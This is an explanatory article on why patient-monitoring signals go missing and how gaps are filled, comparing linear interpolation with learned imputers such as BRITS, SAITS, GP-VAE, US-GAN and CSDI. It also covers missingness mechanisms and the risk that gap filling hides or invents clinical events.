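# Filling gaps in patient-monitoring data with learned models or linear interpolation: reliability and safe use

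## Why patient-monitoring data go missing and what can be done about it

Patient monitoring is the repeated measurement of a person's vital functions by a device, so that clinicians or patients can notice a change in time to act on it. Intensive care units use wired bedside monitors, and wearable patches, armbands and glucose sensors have extended monitoring to general wards and homes. All of these devices lose data. A *gap* is a run of consecutive time points at which a signal has no valid recorded value. *Imputation* is putting estimated values into a gap, and a *fill* is the set of estimated values.

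A patient two days after abdominal surgery might be on a monitor that should report a pulse rate every minute. If the readings stop at 84 beats per minute at 2.30 in the afternoon and resume at 88 at 3.10, the patient may have slept through the gap or had a spell of racing heartbeat that ended before the sensor regained contact. The chart would look the same either way. A person or a piece of software then has to leave the gap blank, draw a straight line from 84 to 88, or use a trained model to reconstruct the missing readings.

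Gaps of that length are common. In *Data availability and usability of a remote device for vital sign monitoring* (Jonkers, de Groot and colleagues, 2026), 45 surgical and gastroenterology patients at a Dutch university hospital wore a newer upper-arm sensor, the viQtor, alongside the hospital's standard wearable, the ViSi Mobile. The median gap lasted one minute on both devices, but the longest pulse-rate gap per patient averaged 36 minutes on the viQtor and 42 minutes on the ViSi Mobile. Once patients took the viQtor home, its average longest gap rose to 87 minutes for pulse rate and to about five hours for breathing rate and oxygen saturation.

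### Values and waveforms

A ward chart mostly shows slow series of single numbers: heart rate, breathing rate, blood pressure, and oxygen saturation (SpO2, the share of haemoglobin in arterial blood that carries oxygen). For people with diabetes, continuous glucose monitoring (CGM) adds the sugar level in the fluid under the skin, usually every five minutes. Even sensors in the same kit can record at different rates. In *The completeness, accuracy and impact on alerts, of wearable vital signs monitoring*, Wilson, Parker and colleagues (2025) fitted hospital patients who had Covid-19 with four sensors. Three reported every minute, while the blood pressure cuff took a reading every hour by day and every two hours at night.

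Devices compute many of these numbers from a waveform, a densely sampled trace. Electrocardiography (ECG) records the heart's electrical signal. Photoplethysmography (PPG), used in smartwatches and finger clips, shines light into the skin and records how the absorption changes with each pulse. *Wireless skin sensors for electrocardiogram and heart rate monitoring* (Senechal, Radeschi and colleagues, 2025) used ECG at 250 samples a second and heart rate at one value a second in a neonatal intensive care unit. At those rates, a four-second gap loses 1,000 ECG samples and about ten of a newborn's heartbeats, yet it may not show in a heart rate that a ward device reports once a minute. For the same reason, gap counts from different studies are rarely comparable. Senechal and colleagues counted every ECG interruption longer than eight milliseconds, while Jonkers and colleagues ignored anything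 up to a minute.

A monitor can also fail to produce a value even though it recorded the waveform needed to calculate it. *A Framework to Evaluate Feasibility, Safety, and Accuracy of Wireless Sensors* covers 757 hours of recording from newborns. The wireless PPG waveform, the light signal from which SpO2 is calculated, was almost complete, but the SpO2 value was missing 34% of the time, compared with 4% on the wired monitor. A method that fills such a gap using only the neighbouring SpO2 values ignores the evidence in the recorded waveform.

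### How long gaps last and what causes them

Several teams have measured how much of the time a ward wearable delivers a usable value. In *Missing data imputation techniques for wireless continuous vital signs monitoring*, van Rossum, Alves da Silva and colleagues (2023) measured this in 52 patients after surgery on the oesophagus, stomach or hip. They and Wilson and colleagues report medians per patient, while Jonkers and colleagues report averages.

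| Study and setting | Heart or pulse rate | Breathing rate | SpO2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jonkers and colleagues, viQtor, ward | 87% | 56% | 48% |
| Jonkers and colleagues, viQtor, home | 77% | 46% | 39% |
| van Rossum and colleagues, ward | 86% | 86% | 46% |
| Wilson and colleagues, ward and intensive care | 84% | 84% | 72% |

Oxygen saturation does worst in every row. One reason, according to *Continuous remote monitoring of postoperative vital signs with the Biobeat patch*, is that the pulsing part of the PPG signal, on which the calculation depends, is only a small fraction of the whole. Movement easily swamps it. At home, the viQtor delivered SpO2 for 52% of the time when patients noted in their diaries that they were resting, and for 21% during light activity such as housework or shopping. (Heavy activity breaks the pattern, with 52% again, though on far less recording time.)

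The studies in the bottom two rows used the same make of chest patch and the same finger probe, but their SpO2 figures differ by 26 points. Part of the difference probably arises because Wilson and colleagues divided by the time each sensor was on the patient, whereas van Rossum and colleagues divided by the total recording time. Part may also arise because Wilson's team watched a dashboard for disconnections and went to the bedside to put sensors back. A hospital without a research team to do this should expect less complete data.

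Averages also hide how unevenly the missing time is spread across gaps. In the recordings of van Rossum and colleagues, most gaps lasted one to five minutes, but the longer ones added up to more missing time. The same holds for glucose sensors in intensive care. *Accuracy, reliability, feasibility and nurse acceptance* lists 155 gaps totalling 193 of 1,337 monitored hours. Of these, 68 lasted under 15 minutes, 35 lasted 15 to 30 minutes and 27 lasted half an hour to two hours. Even if each of those 130 gaps had been as long as its range allows, they would total only 88.5 hours, so the remaining 25 must account for more than half of the missing time. A method that handles five-minute gaps well will therefore fill most gaps but leave most of the missing time unfilled.

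Van Rossum and colleagues traced 60% of their missing data to sensors that had slipped or disconnected. Nearly all the rest had no recorded explanation. Wireless links are a frequent cause of missing data. Senechal and colleagues monitored the same 25 infants with a wired and a wireless system, and found heart rate missing for 9 hours on the wired system and 105 hours on the wireless one. Bluetooth disconnections caused 57% of the wireless loss, and most of them happened during kangaroo care, when a parent holds the baby skin to skin. *The value of Continuous Remote Monitoring in Clinical Decision Making* reports that 49% of heart-rate values were missing for patients at home after weight-loss surgery. The suspected obstacles included newly built houses and a pillow over the sensor. In hospital, patients can walk or be wheeled out of the router's range, and staff may have to remove the sensor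 for examinations and procedures.

Data also go missing when batteries run out or patients tire of wearing the devices. In the study by Wilson and colleagues, the chest patch's battery lasted 72 hours and the finger probe's lasted 48 hours. Of the 48 patients, 19 asked to have the patch removed early and 15 never wore the blood pressure cuff. Among those who did wear it, the cuff delivered only 36% of its readings.

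Glucose readings can go missing at predictable times of day. Braem, Yavuz and colleagues (2024), in *Missing Data Statistics Provide Causal Insights into Data Loss*, examined two weeks of data from 77 people with type 2 diabetes who wore a FreeStyle Libre glucose sensor and a Fitbit. After the team excluded recordings missing more than half their data, the median loss was still 11.1% for glucose and 9.4% for heart rate. The glucose losses clustered around midnight because the sensor stored only eight hours of readings, then overwrote the oldest ones until the wearer scanned it. Someone who scanned at 10 p.m. and next at 7 a.m. lost the readings from 10 to 11 p.m.

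A larger data set shows the same pattern. In *Consequences of Data Loss on Clinical Decision-Making in Continuous Glucose Monitoring*, 92 people, most of them with type 1 diabetes, used FreeStyle Libre sensors for a median of 655 days. Data loss was 35% to 43% between 10 p.m. and 1 a.m., depending on the hour, and about 10% during the rest of the day. Braem and colleagues expect newer sensors with more memory to lose less data, so these figures may not apply to them.

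Whether a gap matters depends on how often anyone needs the value. In *Remote Vital Sign Monitoring in Acutely Unwell Hospital at Home Patients*, Greer, Roman and colleagues (2026) judged their system against the checking intervals of NEWS2, the score that British hospitals use to spot deteriorating patients: at least every 12 hours, every 4 to 6 hours at low risk, and hourly at moderate risk. A live heart rate arrived in 89% of four-hour windows. This figure isn't directly comparable with the 49% loss after weight-loss surgery, because a single reading is enough for a window to count as covered. One reading every four hours would be enough for a nurse on a four-hourly round, but not for software that looks for a ten-minute arrhythmia.

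### Three ways for data to be missing

In 1976 the statistician Donald Rubin classified missing data according to what affects the chance of losing a value. Here M is the pattern of gaps, X_obs is the set of values the device recorded, and X_mis is the set of values it lost.

Data are *missing completely at random* (MCAR) if P(M | X_obs, X_mis) = P(M), meaning that the chance of a gap does not depend on any value, recorded or lost. In *GLU*, which describes software for analysing glucose recordings, Millard, Patel and colleagues (2020) give the example of a sensor that fails by chance.

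Data are *missing at random* (MAR) if P(M | X_obs, X_mis) = P(M | X_obs). The name is confusing because the gaps may follow a pattern, as long as the recorded information accounts for it. The glucose sensors' midnight losses fit this definition, since the clock time of every reading is known. A reading is much more likely to go missing at 11 p.m. than at noon, but 11 p.m. readings from other nights can be used to estimate the lost ones if the two are similar.

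Data are *missing not at random* (MNAR) if the chance of a gap still depends on the lost values even after accounting for everything recorded. Millard and colleagues describe a sensor that cannot register very high glucose. All the values around its gaps are lower than the values inside them, so a fill that relies on those neighbours will be too low.

Which category a gap falls into depends on what else was recorded. In another example from Millard and colleagues, a person removes the sensor to swim, and swimming tends to coincide with low glucose. The average of the remaining readings is then too high. If an activity log shows the swims, and there are enough readings from other swims, the missing data are MAR and an analyst can correct the average. Without the log, they are MNAR.

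The type of fault also doesn't determine whether data go missing at random. *Mitigating data quality challenges in ambulatory wrist-worn wearable monitoring* classifies lost Bluetooth connections as random, which was reasonable for a wristband that could not reconnect by itself. But Senechal and colleagues recorded Bluetooth losses that clustered around times when the infant was being handled, and heart rate may well differ then from its level when the infant is left undisturbed in the cot.

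Braem and colleagues tried to infer the missingness mechanism from gap lengths. If each minute's reading is lost independently, the number of gaps falls exponentially with gap length. The glucose gaps followed this pattern, but the heart-rate gaps included far too many of a single minute, so the team concluded that heart rate was MNAR. That inference is weak because a mixture of brief lost skin contact and long charging breaks would also cause a departure from the exponential curve, even if neither was related to heart rate at the time. Researchers can use gap lengths and clock times to detect a full device memory or a bad habit, as they did here, but not to determine whether the lost values differed from the recorded ones, because the lost values aren't available for comparison. Anyone who fills a gap is therefore making an assumption about the mechanism that the recording alone can't confirm.

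### When the gap is itself a finding

Missing data can be a sign that a patient is in danger if the danger itself makes the signal harder to record. *Continuous Vital Signs Monitoring with a Wireless and Wearable Earsensor* reports that an ear-worn PPG sensor lost 29% to 42% of its data in patients who were hardly moving while they spent the night in a recovery unit after major surgery. Poor blood flow to the skin, which a recovery nurse would want to know about, may have weakened the optical signal until the algorithm returned no value.

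The clearest demonstration comes from *ST waveform analysis for monitoring hypoxic distress in fetal sheep*, which tested a fetal monitor that tracks the ST segment, a part of the ECG that changes when the heart is short of oxygen. The monitor failed to detect an ST waveform 14% of the time at baseline and 62% of the time while the experimenters blocked the umbilical cord, even though the ECG was still reaching it. The experiment covered only sheep and one make of monitor, but the experimenters caused the oxygen shortage themselves, so the rise in signal loss is unlikely to be a coincidence.

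The evidence from human births is observational. *Impact of missing electronic fetal monitoring signals on perinatal asphyxia* (Karmakar, Mendis and colleagues, 2025) analysed cardiotocography (CTG), which records the baby's heart rate and the mother's contractions during labour. The study used up to an hour of CTG before each of 32,242 births at an Australian hospital, of which 860 involved asphyxia, a harmful lack of oxygen around birth. It classed a recording as poor if more than 30% of the fetal heart rate had dropped out, or if the monitor had picked up the mother's heart rate instead for more than 1% of the time. Asphyxia occurred in 3.16% of births with poor recordings and 2.56% of the others. After adjustment for differences between the groups, the odds of asphyxia were 1.47 times as high in births with poor recordings. For dropout alone the odds ratio was 1.58 (95% confidence interval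 1.13 to 2.20), and it rose as dropout increased. A Czech data set of 552 births showed an association in the same direction, but with a much wider confidence interval.

A follow-up in the *International Journal of Gynecology & Obstetrics* distinguished between types of sensor. *Fetal monitor signal loss warns of asphyxia risk* (Yesil, 2026) reports that births in which an electrode on the baby's scalp lost over 30% of its signal had two to three times the odds of asphyxia, depending on the method of adjustment, compared with births in which an external ultrasound sensor lost little. That amounts to one extra case for every 44 such births. The main cohort has the same 32,242 labours and 860 cases as the earlier study, so the total of 46,662 labours overstates how much new evidence the follow-up adds. Most of the new data come from 13,872 labours in Australian community hospitals, and the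 size of the effect varied across the validation groups. The comparison may also be biased, because staff tend to attach a scalp electrode when the ultrasound trace is already poor or worrying, and statistical adjustment may not remove all of that difference.

Neither analysis shows that lost signal harms babies. Yesil mentions fetal movement, swelling of the scalp and excessive contractions, all of which can break electrical contact during a difficult labour. Equipment faults also occur. TRFT Library and Knowledge Service's *Radiofrequency (RF) Safety Considerations for Wireless Cardiotocography (CTG) Monitoring Systems (DSI/2026/012)* (2026) summarises a review by the British device regulator, the MHRA, which named dropouts, signal crossover and erroneous traces in wireless CTG systems as risks to patients. A midwife can't tell from the screen what caused a gap, which is a good reason to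 check on the mother and baby.

The person reading a CTG trace may not see that data are missing. Karmakar and colleagues point out that CTG machines smooth over missing values before drawing the trace, and they show a recording with more than 30% dropout that looks adequate on the display. The manufacturer of such a machine has already chosen to fill the gaps. However good the fill is, it hides the fact that data were missing unless the display also marks where the gap was.

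### Leaving, interpolating or predicting

Leaving a gap unfilled is reasonable, and some analyses can handle an incomplete series. Greer and colleagues imputed nothing. *Fetal heart rate development during labour*, a study in which around 30% of the data were missing, also left the gaps unfilled because estimated signals could introduce artefacts or skew the distribution. Unfilled gaps are a problem for analyses that need an unbroken series. By default, the software of Millard and colleagues discards every day of glucose data that contains a gap, so one missing reading can lead to the loss of 287 valid ones.

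*Linear interpolation* joins the last value before the gap to the first value after it with a straight line. It is so common that many users hardly think of it as imputation. Braem and colleagues used it to put glucose readings on a regular 15-minute grid, but marked a grid point as missing if it lay 18 minutes or more from the nearest real readings. A simpler method, *last observation carried forward* (LOCF), repeats the last measured value until a new one arrives.

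A *learned imputer* is a model trained on many recordings to predict missing values from the observed ones. One recent example, *FHRFormer*, uses a transformer (the type of neural network behind current language models) to fill dropouts in the fetal heart rate and forecast how the rate will continue. It is intended for wearable monitors, which slip when the mother moves. Linear interpolation uses only the values at the two ends of a gap, whereas a learned imputer can use the shape of the signal over a much longer stretch and patterns common to many patients.

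Gaps can be filled after the signal returns, using data from both sides (*retrospective filling*), or during the gap, using only past data (*live filling*). Linear interpolation can't be used live because it needs the first reading after the gap, so a bedside display can only show LOCF, a forecast or a blank. In the surgical example, nobody could have drawn the line from 84 to 88 before 3.10, and by then an emergency during the gap could have been up to 40 minutes old.

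Sometimes the real values arrive late. In *Wireless Remote Home Monitoring of Vital Signs in Patients Discharged Early*, patients wore a patch at home after oesophageal surgery, and staff checked the data each morning. On average, 25% of the data were missing at the morning check, but only 14% were missing from the final record. The number of gaps longer than four hours fell from 35 to 19. Filling the gaps each morning would have put estimates in place of some measurements that arrived later, so software that fills gaps live needs a rule for replacing estimates when the measurements arrive.

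### Testing a fill against hidden values

Researchers cannot check the accuracy of values filled into a real gap because the true values are unknown. They instead use a *masking test*, in which they hide part of a complete recording, fill the hidden part with each method, and compare the results with what the sensor measured.

Van Rossum and colleagues took three-hour windows with no missing values from their ward recordings. They hid one stretch of data at a random position in the last two hours of each window, and did this 30 times for each of six gap lengths from 5 to 60 minutes. The 1,743 windows gave 313,740 artificial gaps.

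This design uses only unbroken three-hour stretches. Since movement breaks the signal, these stretches probably over-represent patients who were lying still. The hidden values are also missing completely at random (MCAR), because their position is chosen at random. A good score therefore shows that a method can restore values lost by chance from a clean recording, which is easier than filling many real gaps.

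The score itself is usually one of two averages. With x_i for the true value at time point i, x̂_i for the fill and n for the number of hidden points, the mean absolute error is MAE = (1/n) Σ |x_i − x̂_i|, and the root mean squared error is RMSE = √[(1/n) Σ (x_i − x̂_i)²]. Suppose that a heart rate reads 80 before a three-minute gap and 84 after it, and that it briefly jumped in between:

| Minute | True value | Straight line | Alternative fill |
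|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 82 | 81 | 87 |
| 2 | 94 | 82 | 90 |
| 3 | 84 | 83 | 89 |

The line is wrong by 1, 12 and 1 beats per minute, and the alternative by 5, 4 and 5. Each set of errors adds up to 14, so both fills have an MAE of 4.7. RMSE squares the errors, so the line's single large error counts for more. The line's RMSE is √(146/3), or 7.0, and the alternative's is √(66/3), or 4.7.

Linear interpolation is nearly exact for two minutes out of three but misses the *transient*, a short, clinically important departure from the stable level. The learned model captures most of the peak but is too high on either side of it. This difference hardly matters for a two-hour average, but it determines whether the event appears at all when an alarm is set at 90. If this gap were one of a thousand in a test and the other 999 came from a steady heart rate, the average errors would barely reflect the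 missed peak.

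## How linear interpolation and learned models fill a gap

Linear interpolation takes two readings and one line of arithmetic. If the last value before the gap is x_a, at time t_a, and the first value after it is x_b, at time t_b, the fill at any time t in between is

x̂(t) = x_a + (x_b − x_a) × (t − t_a) / (t_b − t_a)

Suppose a glucose sensor reads 110 mg/dL at noon, loses contact, and next reads 120 at 1 p.m. Linear interpolation estimates the 12:30 value as 110 + 10 × 30/60 = 115. If the sensor normally reports every five minutes, it missed eleven readings, and interpolation fills them with values that rise by about 0.83 mg/dL each. If a meal had raised the true value to 180 at 12:30, the estimate would still be 115, because interpolation uses only the readings at noon and 1 p.m.

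### What a straight line can and cannot do

Linear interpolation fills a gap with a weighted average of the readings at either end, using weights that depend only on time. The filled values therefore never rise above the higher reading or fall below the lower one. They cannot show a peak within the gap, whether false or real, and they cannot cross an alarm threshold unless one of the end readings is past it.

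An error in the reading on either side of the gap carries over into the filled values. After a sensor slips and a nurse refits it, the first new reading may be off. If the sensor showed 140 at 1 p.m. instead of 120, the midpoint would move from 115 to 125. Anyone with the chart could trace that change to the 1 p.m. reading by hand. Linear interpolation also uses no training data, so it works the same way for a newborn as for an athlete.

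The line's maximum error depends on the length of the gap and how sharply the signal bends. For a smooth signal, the error is at most C(t_b − t_a)²/8, where C is the fastest rate at which the signal's slope changes during the gap. If the lunchtime glucose curve is a parabola, the worst error over the hour is 65 mg/dL. Over any 15-minute stretch of the same curve, it is about 4 mg/dL, because a quarter of the length gives a sixteenth of the error. Nobody at the bedside knows C for the missing stretch, so the bound is little help there, but it explains why linear interpolation can be harmless over ten minutes and badly wrong over an hour. Cao, Wang and colleagues (2018), in *BRITS*, describe smoothing methods as assuming that the signal makes no sudden wave while it is missing.

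A *spline* replaces the straight line with a smooth curve that matches the slopes at both ends of the gap. If glucose was rising by 2 mg/dL per minute at noon and falling by 2 mg/dL per minute at 1 p.m., a cubic spline passes through 145 at 12:30. That is closer to 180, but slopes calculated from noisy readings are unreliable. An error of 1 mg/dL per minute in one slope shifts the midpoint by 7.5 mg/dL, and a spline can overshoot both end readings even when glucose was steady during the gap.

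In live use, software can't draw the line or the spline, and LOCF would show 110 at 12.30. Le Naour, Nabil and colleagues (2025), in *Are Time-Indexed Foundation Models the Future of Time Series Imputation?*, also tested a rule that repeats the value from the same time on an earlier day or week. This rule also works live, as long as one day resembles the next.

### Training a model by hiding values

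Developers usually train a learned imputer much as researchers test one, by hiding values that the sensor recorded. The model receives the recording with these extra gaps, together with a *mask*, a grid of ones and zeros that marks which values are present. It returns an estimate for every time point. A loss function, often the MAE, measures how far the estimates are from the hidden values, and an optimisation algorithm adjusts the model's parameters to lower the loss. This cycle repeats over thousands of recordings until the error on a separate set stops falling.

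In use, the software keeps every measured value and takes the model's output only where a value is missing. Du, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *TSI-Bench*, a benchmark of 28 imputation methods, write this as

X̂ = M ⊙ X + (1 − M) ⊙ X̄

Here X is the recording, M is the mask, X̄ is the model's output, and ⊙ multiplies matching entries. The result keeps the measured reading where M is 1 and uses the model's output where M is 0.

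The values that developers hide during training determine what kind of gap a model learns to fill. If they hide scattered single values, most of these still have a measured neighbour one step away, whereas a slipped patch can remove an hour of readings. This difference matters because Du and colleagues, in *TSI-Bench*, generally measured larger errors for continuous stretches than for scattered points. *CSDI* (Tashiro, Song and colleagues, 2021) gives several options for choosing which values to hide. One is to hide a random share of them. Another is to take the positions of the real gaps in one recording and hide the values at the same positions in a different recording, which gives the training gaps realistic lengths. Mixing the two reduces the risk that the model works only on the gap patterns in its training set.

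The original studies of four of the models below (BRITS, SAITS, GP-VAE and CSDI) all used the same public collection of intensive care records, the PhysioNet Challenge 2012 data. It covers the first 48 hours of each stay, with about 35 variables, and roughly 80% of its hourly entries are empty. Many are empty because nobody ordered the test. Kazijevs and Samad (2023), in *Deep Imputation of Missing Values in Time Series Health Data*, point out that doctors tend not to order a laboratory test when they expect a normal or unchanged result. The gap is different when a wearable patch loses its Bluetooth link, because it interrupts a signal that otherwise arrives every minute. A model design that does well on the intensive care records can combine many sparse variables, but filling gaps in a wearable heart-rate signal is a somewhat different task. Errors on these records are in standard deviations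 of each variable, so an MAE of 0.28 means that the filled values were off by 0.28 standard deviations on average.

### BRITS: recurrent networks in two directions

A recurrent neural network processes a recording one time step at a time. At each step it updates its *hidden state*, a list of numbers that summarises the steps so far. BRITS (Bidirectional Recurrent Imputation for Time Series) runs two such networks over the recording, one from start to end and one from end to start.

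At every step, each network estimates each signal in two ways. A history estimate comes from the hidden state. A companion estimate comes from the other signals at the same moment, and Cao and colleagues fix the relevant weights at zero so that a signal cannot contribute to its own estimate. The network then blends the two:

blend = β × companion estimate + (1 − β) × history estimate

The weight β lies between 0 and 1. The model computes it from which signals are present and how long each one has been missing. If the sensor recorded a value at this step, the network passes that value to the next step. Otherwise, it passes the blend.

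Suppose a patient's heart rate is missing at 3 p.m. The history estimate is 84 beats per minute, but blood pressure and breathing rate have both changed, so the companion estimate is 100. With β at 0.75, the forward network combines these into an estimate of 96. If the backward network estimates 90, BRITS fills in the average, 93. It outputs one best guess for each time point and doesn't show how much the two networks differed.

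Earlier readings become out of date during a long gap, so BRITS multiplies the hidden state by a decay factor, γ = exp(−max(0, wδ + b)), where δ is the time since the last reading and w and b are learned in training. If w were 0.05 per minute and b were zero, the factor would be 0.61 after ten minutes and 0.05 after an hour. Kazijevs and Samad explain that in a related model, CATSI, a factor of this kind moves the starting estimate away from the last reading and towards the variable's average as that reading ages. An hour into a gap, such a fill may depend more on typical values than on the patient's last measured value.

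BRITS needs no artificial holes in training, because each network estimates a value before receiving it, so the recorded values can be used to check the estimates. In a real gap, this check is delayed until the next recorded value. In an example from Cao and colleagues, steps 5 to 7 of a series are missing. The forward network's estimate for step 8 depends on its estimates for those three steps, so the error at step 8 is the first indication of how accurate they were. An early mistake can also grow as the network feeds its own estimates back in. The backward network helps because it runs through the series in reverse, so its estimate for step 5 can be checked at the very next step it reaches, step 4. The loss also penalises disagreement between the two directions.

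Cao and colleagues also tested reduced versions of the model on the intensive care records, after hiding 10% of the measured values at random:

| Version | Own history only | Own history and other signals |
|---|---|---|
| Forward only | 0.395 | 0.300 |
| Both directions | 0.361 | 0.281 |

The other signals lowered the MAE by 22% to 24%, and the backward pass lowered it by 6% to 9%. Most of the benefit in this test therefore came from the other signals, which linear interpolation does not use. However, the test hid values one at a time, so it provides little evidence about accuracy when several signals are missing in the same hour.

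BRITS does not require the signal to be smooth or linear, but it does rely on lost values following the same patterns as recorded ones. Cao and colleagues nevertheless count it as an advantage that BRITS makes no specific assumption about the data, and *Missing data imputation for noisy time-series data and applications in healthcare* (2024) repeats the point. *Imputing Missing Data in Longitudinal Life-Logging Athlete Data* (2026) describes BRITS as needing substantial data and being harder to interpret and compute than MICE, an established statistical method that predicts each variable from the others by regression.

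### SAITS: self-attention and two training losses

*SAITS* (Du, Cote and Liu, 2022) uses *self-attention*, the central mechanism of transformers, to process all time steps at once instead of step by step. For each time t, the model computes a positive weight a_ts for every other time s, and these weights add up to one. It then forms the sum Σ a_ts v_s, where v_s is a learned summary of the data at time s.

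Linear interpolation and SAITS, a learned model, both use weighted sums to fill gaps. Linear interpolation sums only two terms, the measured values on either side of the gap, and their weights depend only on time. SAITS computes its weights from the content of the recording, so a stretch from six hours earlier can get a large weight if the signals then behaved as they did around the gap. SAITS then passes the sums through further layers to produce an estimate, which can lie above or below every measured value. It can therefore restore a peak that occurred during the gap, but it can also produce one that never happened.

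SAITS sets the attention weight a_tt to zero, which keeps the input at time t out of the attention sum for time t. Its first attention block fills the gaps provisionally, and its second works on the completed recording. A learned weighting then combines their results into a single estimate for each missing value.

Training minimises the sum of two losses. The *masked imputation* loss is the MAE on a random 20% of the measured values, which the developers hide from the model. The *observed reconstruction* loss is the MAE on the values they leave visible.

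When Du and colleagues trained an ordinary transformer on the reconstruction loss alone, it reproduced the visible values very accurately, but its error on the missing ones rose from the beginning of training. The loss did not depend on the missing values, and a transformer that receives the whole recording at once can simply copy the visible ones. With the masked loss alone, the model filled gaps almost as well as with both losses, but it no longer reproduced the visible values. A model's close agreement with the measured parts of a trace is therefore no evidence that it can fill the gaps.

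SAITS trains quickly for its size because it processes all time steps in parallel. On the intensive care records, it took 5.0 seconds per pass through the data with 5.3 million parameters, while BRITS took 12.8 seconds with 0.7 million. SAITS also avoids letting errors build up from one estimate to the next. Its developers tested it only on values missing completely at random, as is common in the field.

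### GP-VAE: samples from a smooth hidden state

BRITS and SAITS return the same fill for a gap each time they process a recording, whereas generative models can produce many different fills for it.

*GP-VAE* (Fortuin, Baranchuk and colleagues, 2019) builds on a variational autoencoder, which has two networks. An encoder compresses the readings into a short list of numbers for each time point, the *latent state*, and a decoder turns that state back into readings. The researchers suggest thinking of the latent state as the patient's physiological condition, with heart rate and blood pressure as its measurable signs. If blood pressure is missing, a raised heart rate now and a raised blood pressure an hour ago both provide information about the state, and therefore about the missing value.

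A *Gaussian process*, a probability distribution over curves, links the latent states over time. Before the model takes any readings into account, the link between the states at times τ and τ′ is

k(τ, τ′) = σ² / (1 + (τ − τ′)²/ℓ²)

When the time scale ℓ is one hour, the correlation between states is 0.5 if they are one hour apart and 0.1 if they are three hours apart. The usual bell-shaped formula would give 0.61 and 0.01. Fortuin and colleagues chose the formula with the slower decline in correlation because medical signals change on several time scales at once.

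Training rewards the model for reproducing the measured readings and penalises latent curves that are improbable under the Gaussian process. Together, the compression and the penalty limit how much the model can simply copy its input. To fill a gap, the software samples a latent curve compatible with the recording and decodes it into readings. Repeated sampling gives different fills, and their spread serves as a measure of uncertainty.

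The resulting curves are smoother than the data. Fortuin and colleagues regard this as an advantage because less noise makes trends easier to recognise. In patient monitoring, smoothing is also the method's main hazard, because a two-minute fall in blood pressure can look much like noise. Fortuin and colleagues also call the approach interpretable, but Du and colleagues object in the SAITS paper that the latent variables of such models often correspond to nothing concrete in the data.

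### US-GAN: a generator and a discriminator

A generative adversarial network (GAN) consists of two networks. The generator fills the gaps, and the discriminator classifies the values in the completed recording as measured or filled. Training adjusts the discriminator to make fewer mistakes and the generator to cause more of them. If training succeeds, the filled values are statistically indistinguishable from measured ones.

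Miao, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *Generative Semi-supervised Learning for Multivariate Time Series Imputation*, add two components. A "temporal reminder matrix" helps the discriminator tell measured values from fills, so the generator has to produce more realistic fills. A third network, a classifier, predicts a label for the whole recording, and the generator fills the gaps to match that label. They call the model SSGAN, but *TSI-Bench* lists it as US-GAN. In a hospital, the label might be a diagnosis or whether the patient survived. The filled values would be poor evidence for a diagnosis, because the predicted diagnosis helped to shape them.

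In *TSI-Bench*, Du and colleagues class US-GAN as a generative method. Such methods can fill the same gap in different ways, but a GAN does so only if its generator receives random numbers along with the recording. Otherwise, the trained generator fills a given recording the same way every time.

Miao and colleagues prove that their model's estimates converge to the true distribution of the data when training reaches equilibrium. In practice, training may not reach equilibrium. GANs are prone to unstable training and to *mode collapse*, in which the generator keeps producing a few outputs that pass as real. In the benchmark, US-GAN had an MAE of 0.310 with a standard deviation of 0.003 on one set of intensive care records. On data from electricity transformers, its MAE was 0.458 and the standard deviation was 0.590, larger than the MAE itself.

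### CSDI: from random noise to a fill

Diffusion models, best known from image generators, produce data by removing noise in small steps. CSDI (Conditional Score-based Diffusion models for Imputation) uses this process to fill gaps.

For training, the developers hide some measured values, x_0, and mix them with random noise ε:

x_t = √α_t × x_0 + √(1 − α_t) × ε

As the step number t rises from 1 to 50, α_t falls from almost 1 to almost 0, so x_50 is almost pure noise. The network receives the noisy values, the step number and the remaining measured values, which have no added noise. It estimates the added noise ε, and the loss is the squared difference between this estimate and ε.

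To fill a gap, the software runs this process in reverse. For the lunchtime glucose gap, it would start with eleven random numbers in place of the missing readings. The network uses the readings before noon and after 1 p.m. to estimate how much of each number is noise. The software removes part of that noise, adds a smaller amount of new noise, and repeats. After 50 rounds it has a plausible curve. If the training recordings contain both quiet hours and meals between readings like these, some runs should produce curves that stay near 115, and others should produce curves that rise well above it. A model that gives only one value per time point can only return a compromise between them.

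Tashiro and colleagues drew 100 fills for each gap, using the median as the best guess and the 5th and 95th percentiles as the bounds of an uncertainty band. In their experiments, leaving the measured readings free of noise improved accuracy. With 10% of the values in the intensive care records hidden, CSDI had a mean absolute error (MAE) of 0.217, compared with 0.326 for an otherwise similar diffusion model that also added noise to the measured readings.

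The type of noise matters too. CSDI uses white noise, which is equally strong at all frequencies. Bishop, Si and colleagues (2025), in *tBN-CSDI*, argue that white noise can hide small, fast changes in a signal. Their variant begins each fill mostly with white noise, to recover the broad shape, then shifts towards "blue" noise, which is strongest at high frequencies, to recover detail. They report errors more than 30% lower when most of the data are missing. This is promising for brief changes, but their medical evidence comes from the same PhysioNet intensive care collection, which researchers usually process into hourly values. The results don't show that the method can recover an event that lasts a few minutes.

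### What the extra information brings, and what it exposes a fill to

Linear interpolation gives 115 for 12.30 whether the wearer was fasting or eating. A learned model could be more accurate with the right information, but each additional source can fail in a different way.

*Other signals* can help a lot when they are closely related to the missing one. Le Naour and colleagues hid two full days at a time from records of solar power output. One of their models, TabPFN-TS, had an error of 0.175 when it used the power record alone and 0.052 when it also received the measured sunlight. For national electricity demand, adding the temperature barely changed the error (0.146 against 0.143). The study assumed that the companion series was always complete. This is often untrue of wearables, because one device supplies several signals. The chest patch in the study by van Rossum and colleagues measured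 both heart rate and breathing rate, and when it slipped, both were liable to disappear. A model that had learned to estimate one from the other would then lose its best source of information.

*Time of day* is almost always available. TabPFN-TS receives it as sine and cosine waves with daily and weekly periods, and can use these to pick up regular patterns, such as a rise after breakfast. On a night shift or a fasting day, the same pattern leads the model to fill in a rise that didn't happen. *Meal and insulin records* are more specific. An entry for lunch at noon would justify a fill well above 115. If the wearer forgot to log the meal, the model has hardly more information than linear interpolation uses, and if the wearer logged a meal but skipped it, the fill may show a peak that didn't occur.

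A learned imputer gets all its information about typical courses from other patients' recordings, so its estimates depend on the people and devices in its training set. Developers normally rescale each signal by its mean and standard deviation in the training data. If heart rate there averaged 85 with a standard deviation of 15, a healthy newborn's heart rate of 150 would be more than four standard deviations above the mean, where the model has had almost no data to learn from. A new sensor that reads slightly higher, reports less often or smooths its output more would cause a milder version of the same problem.

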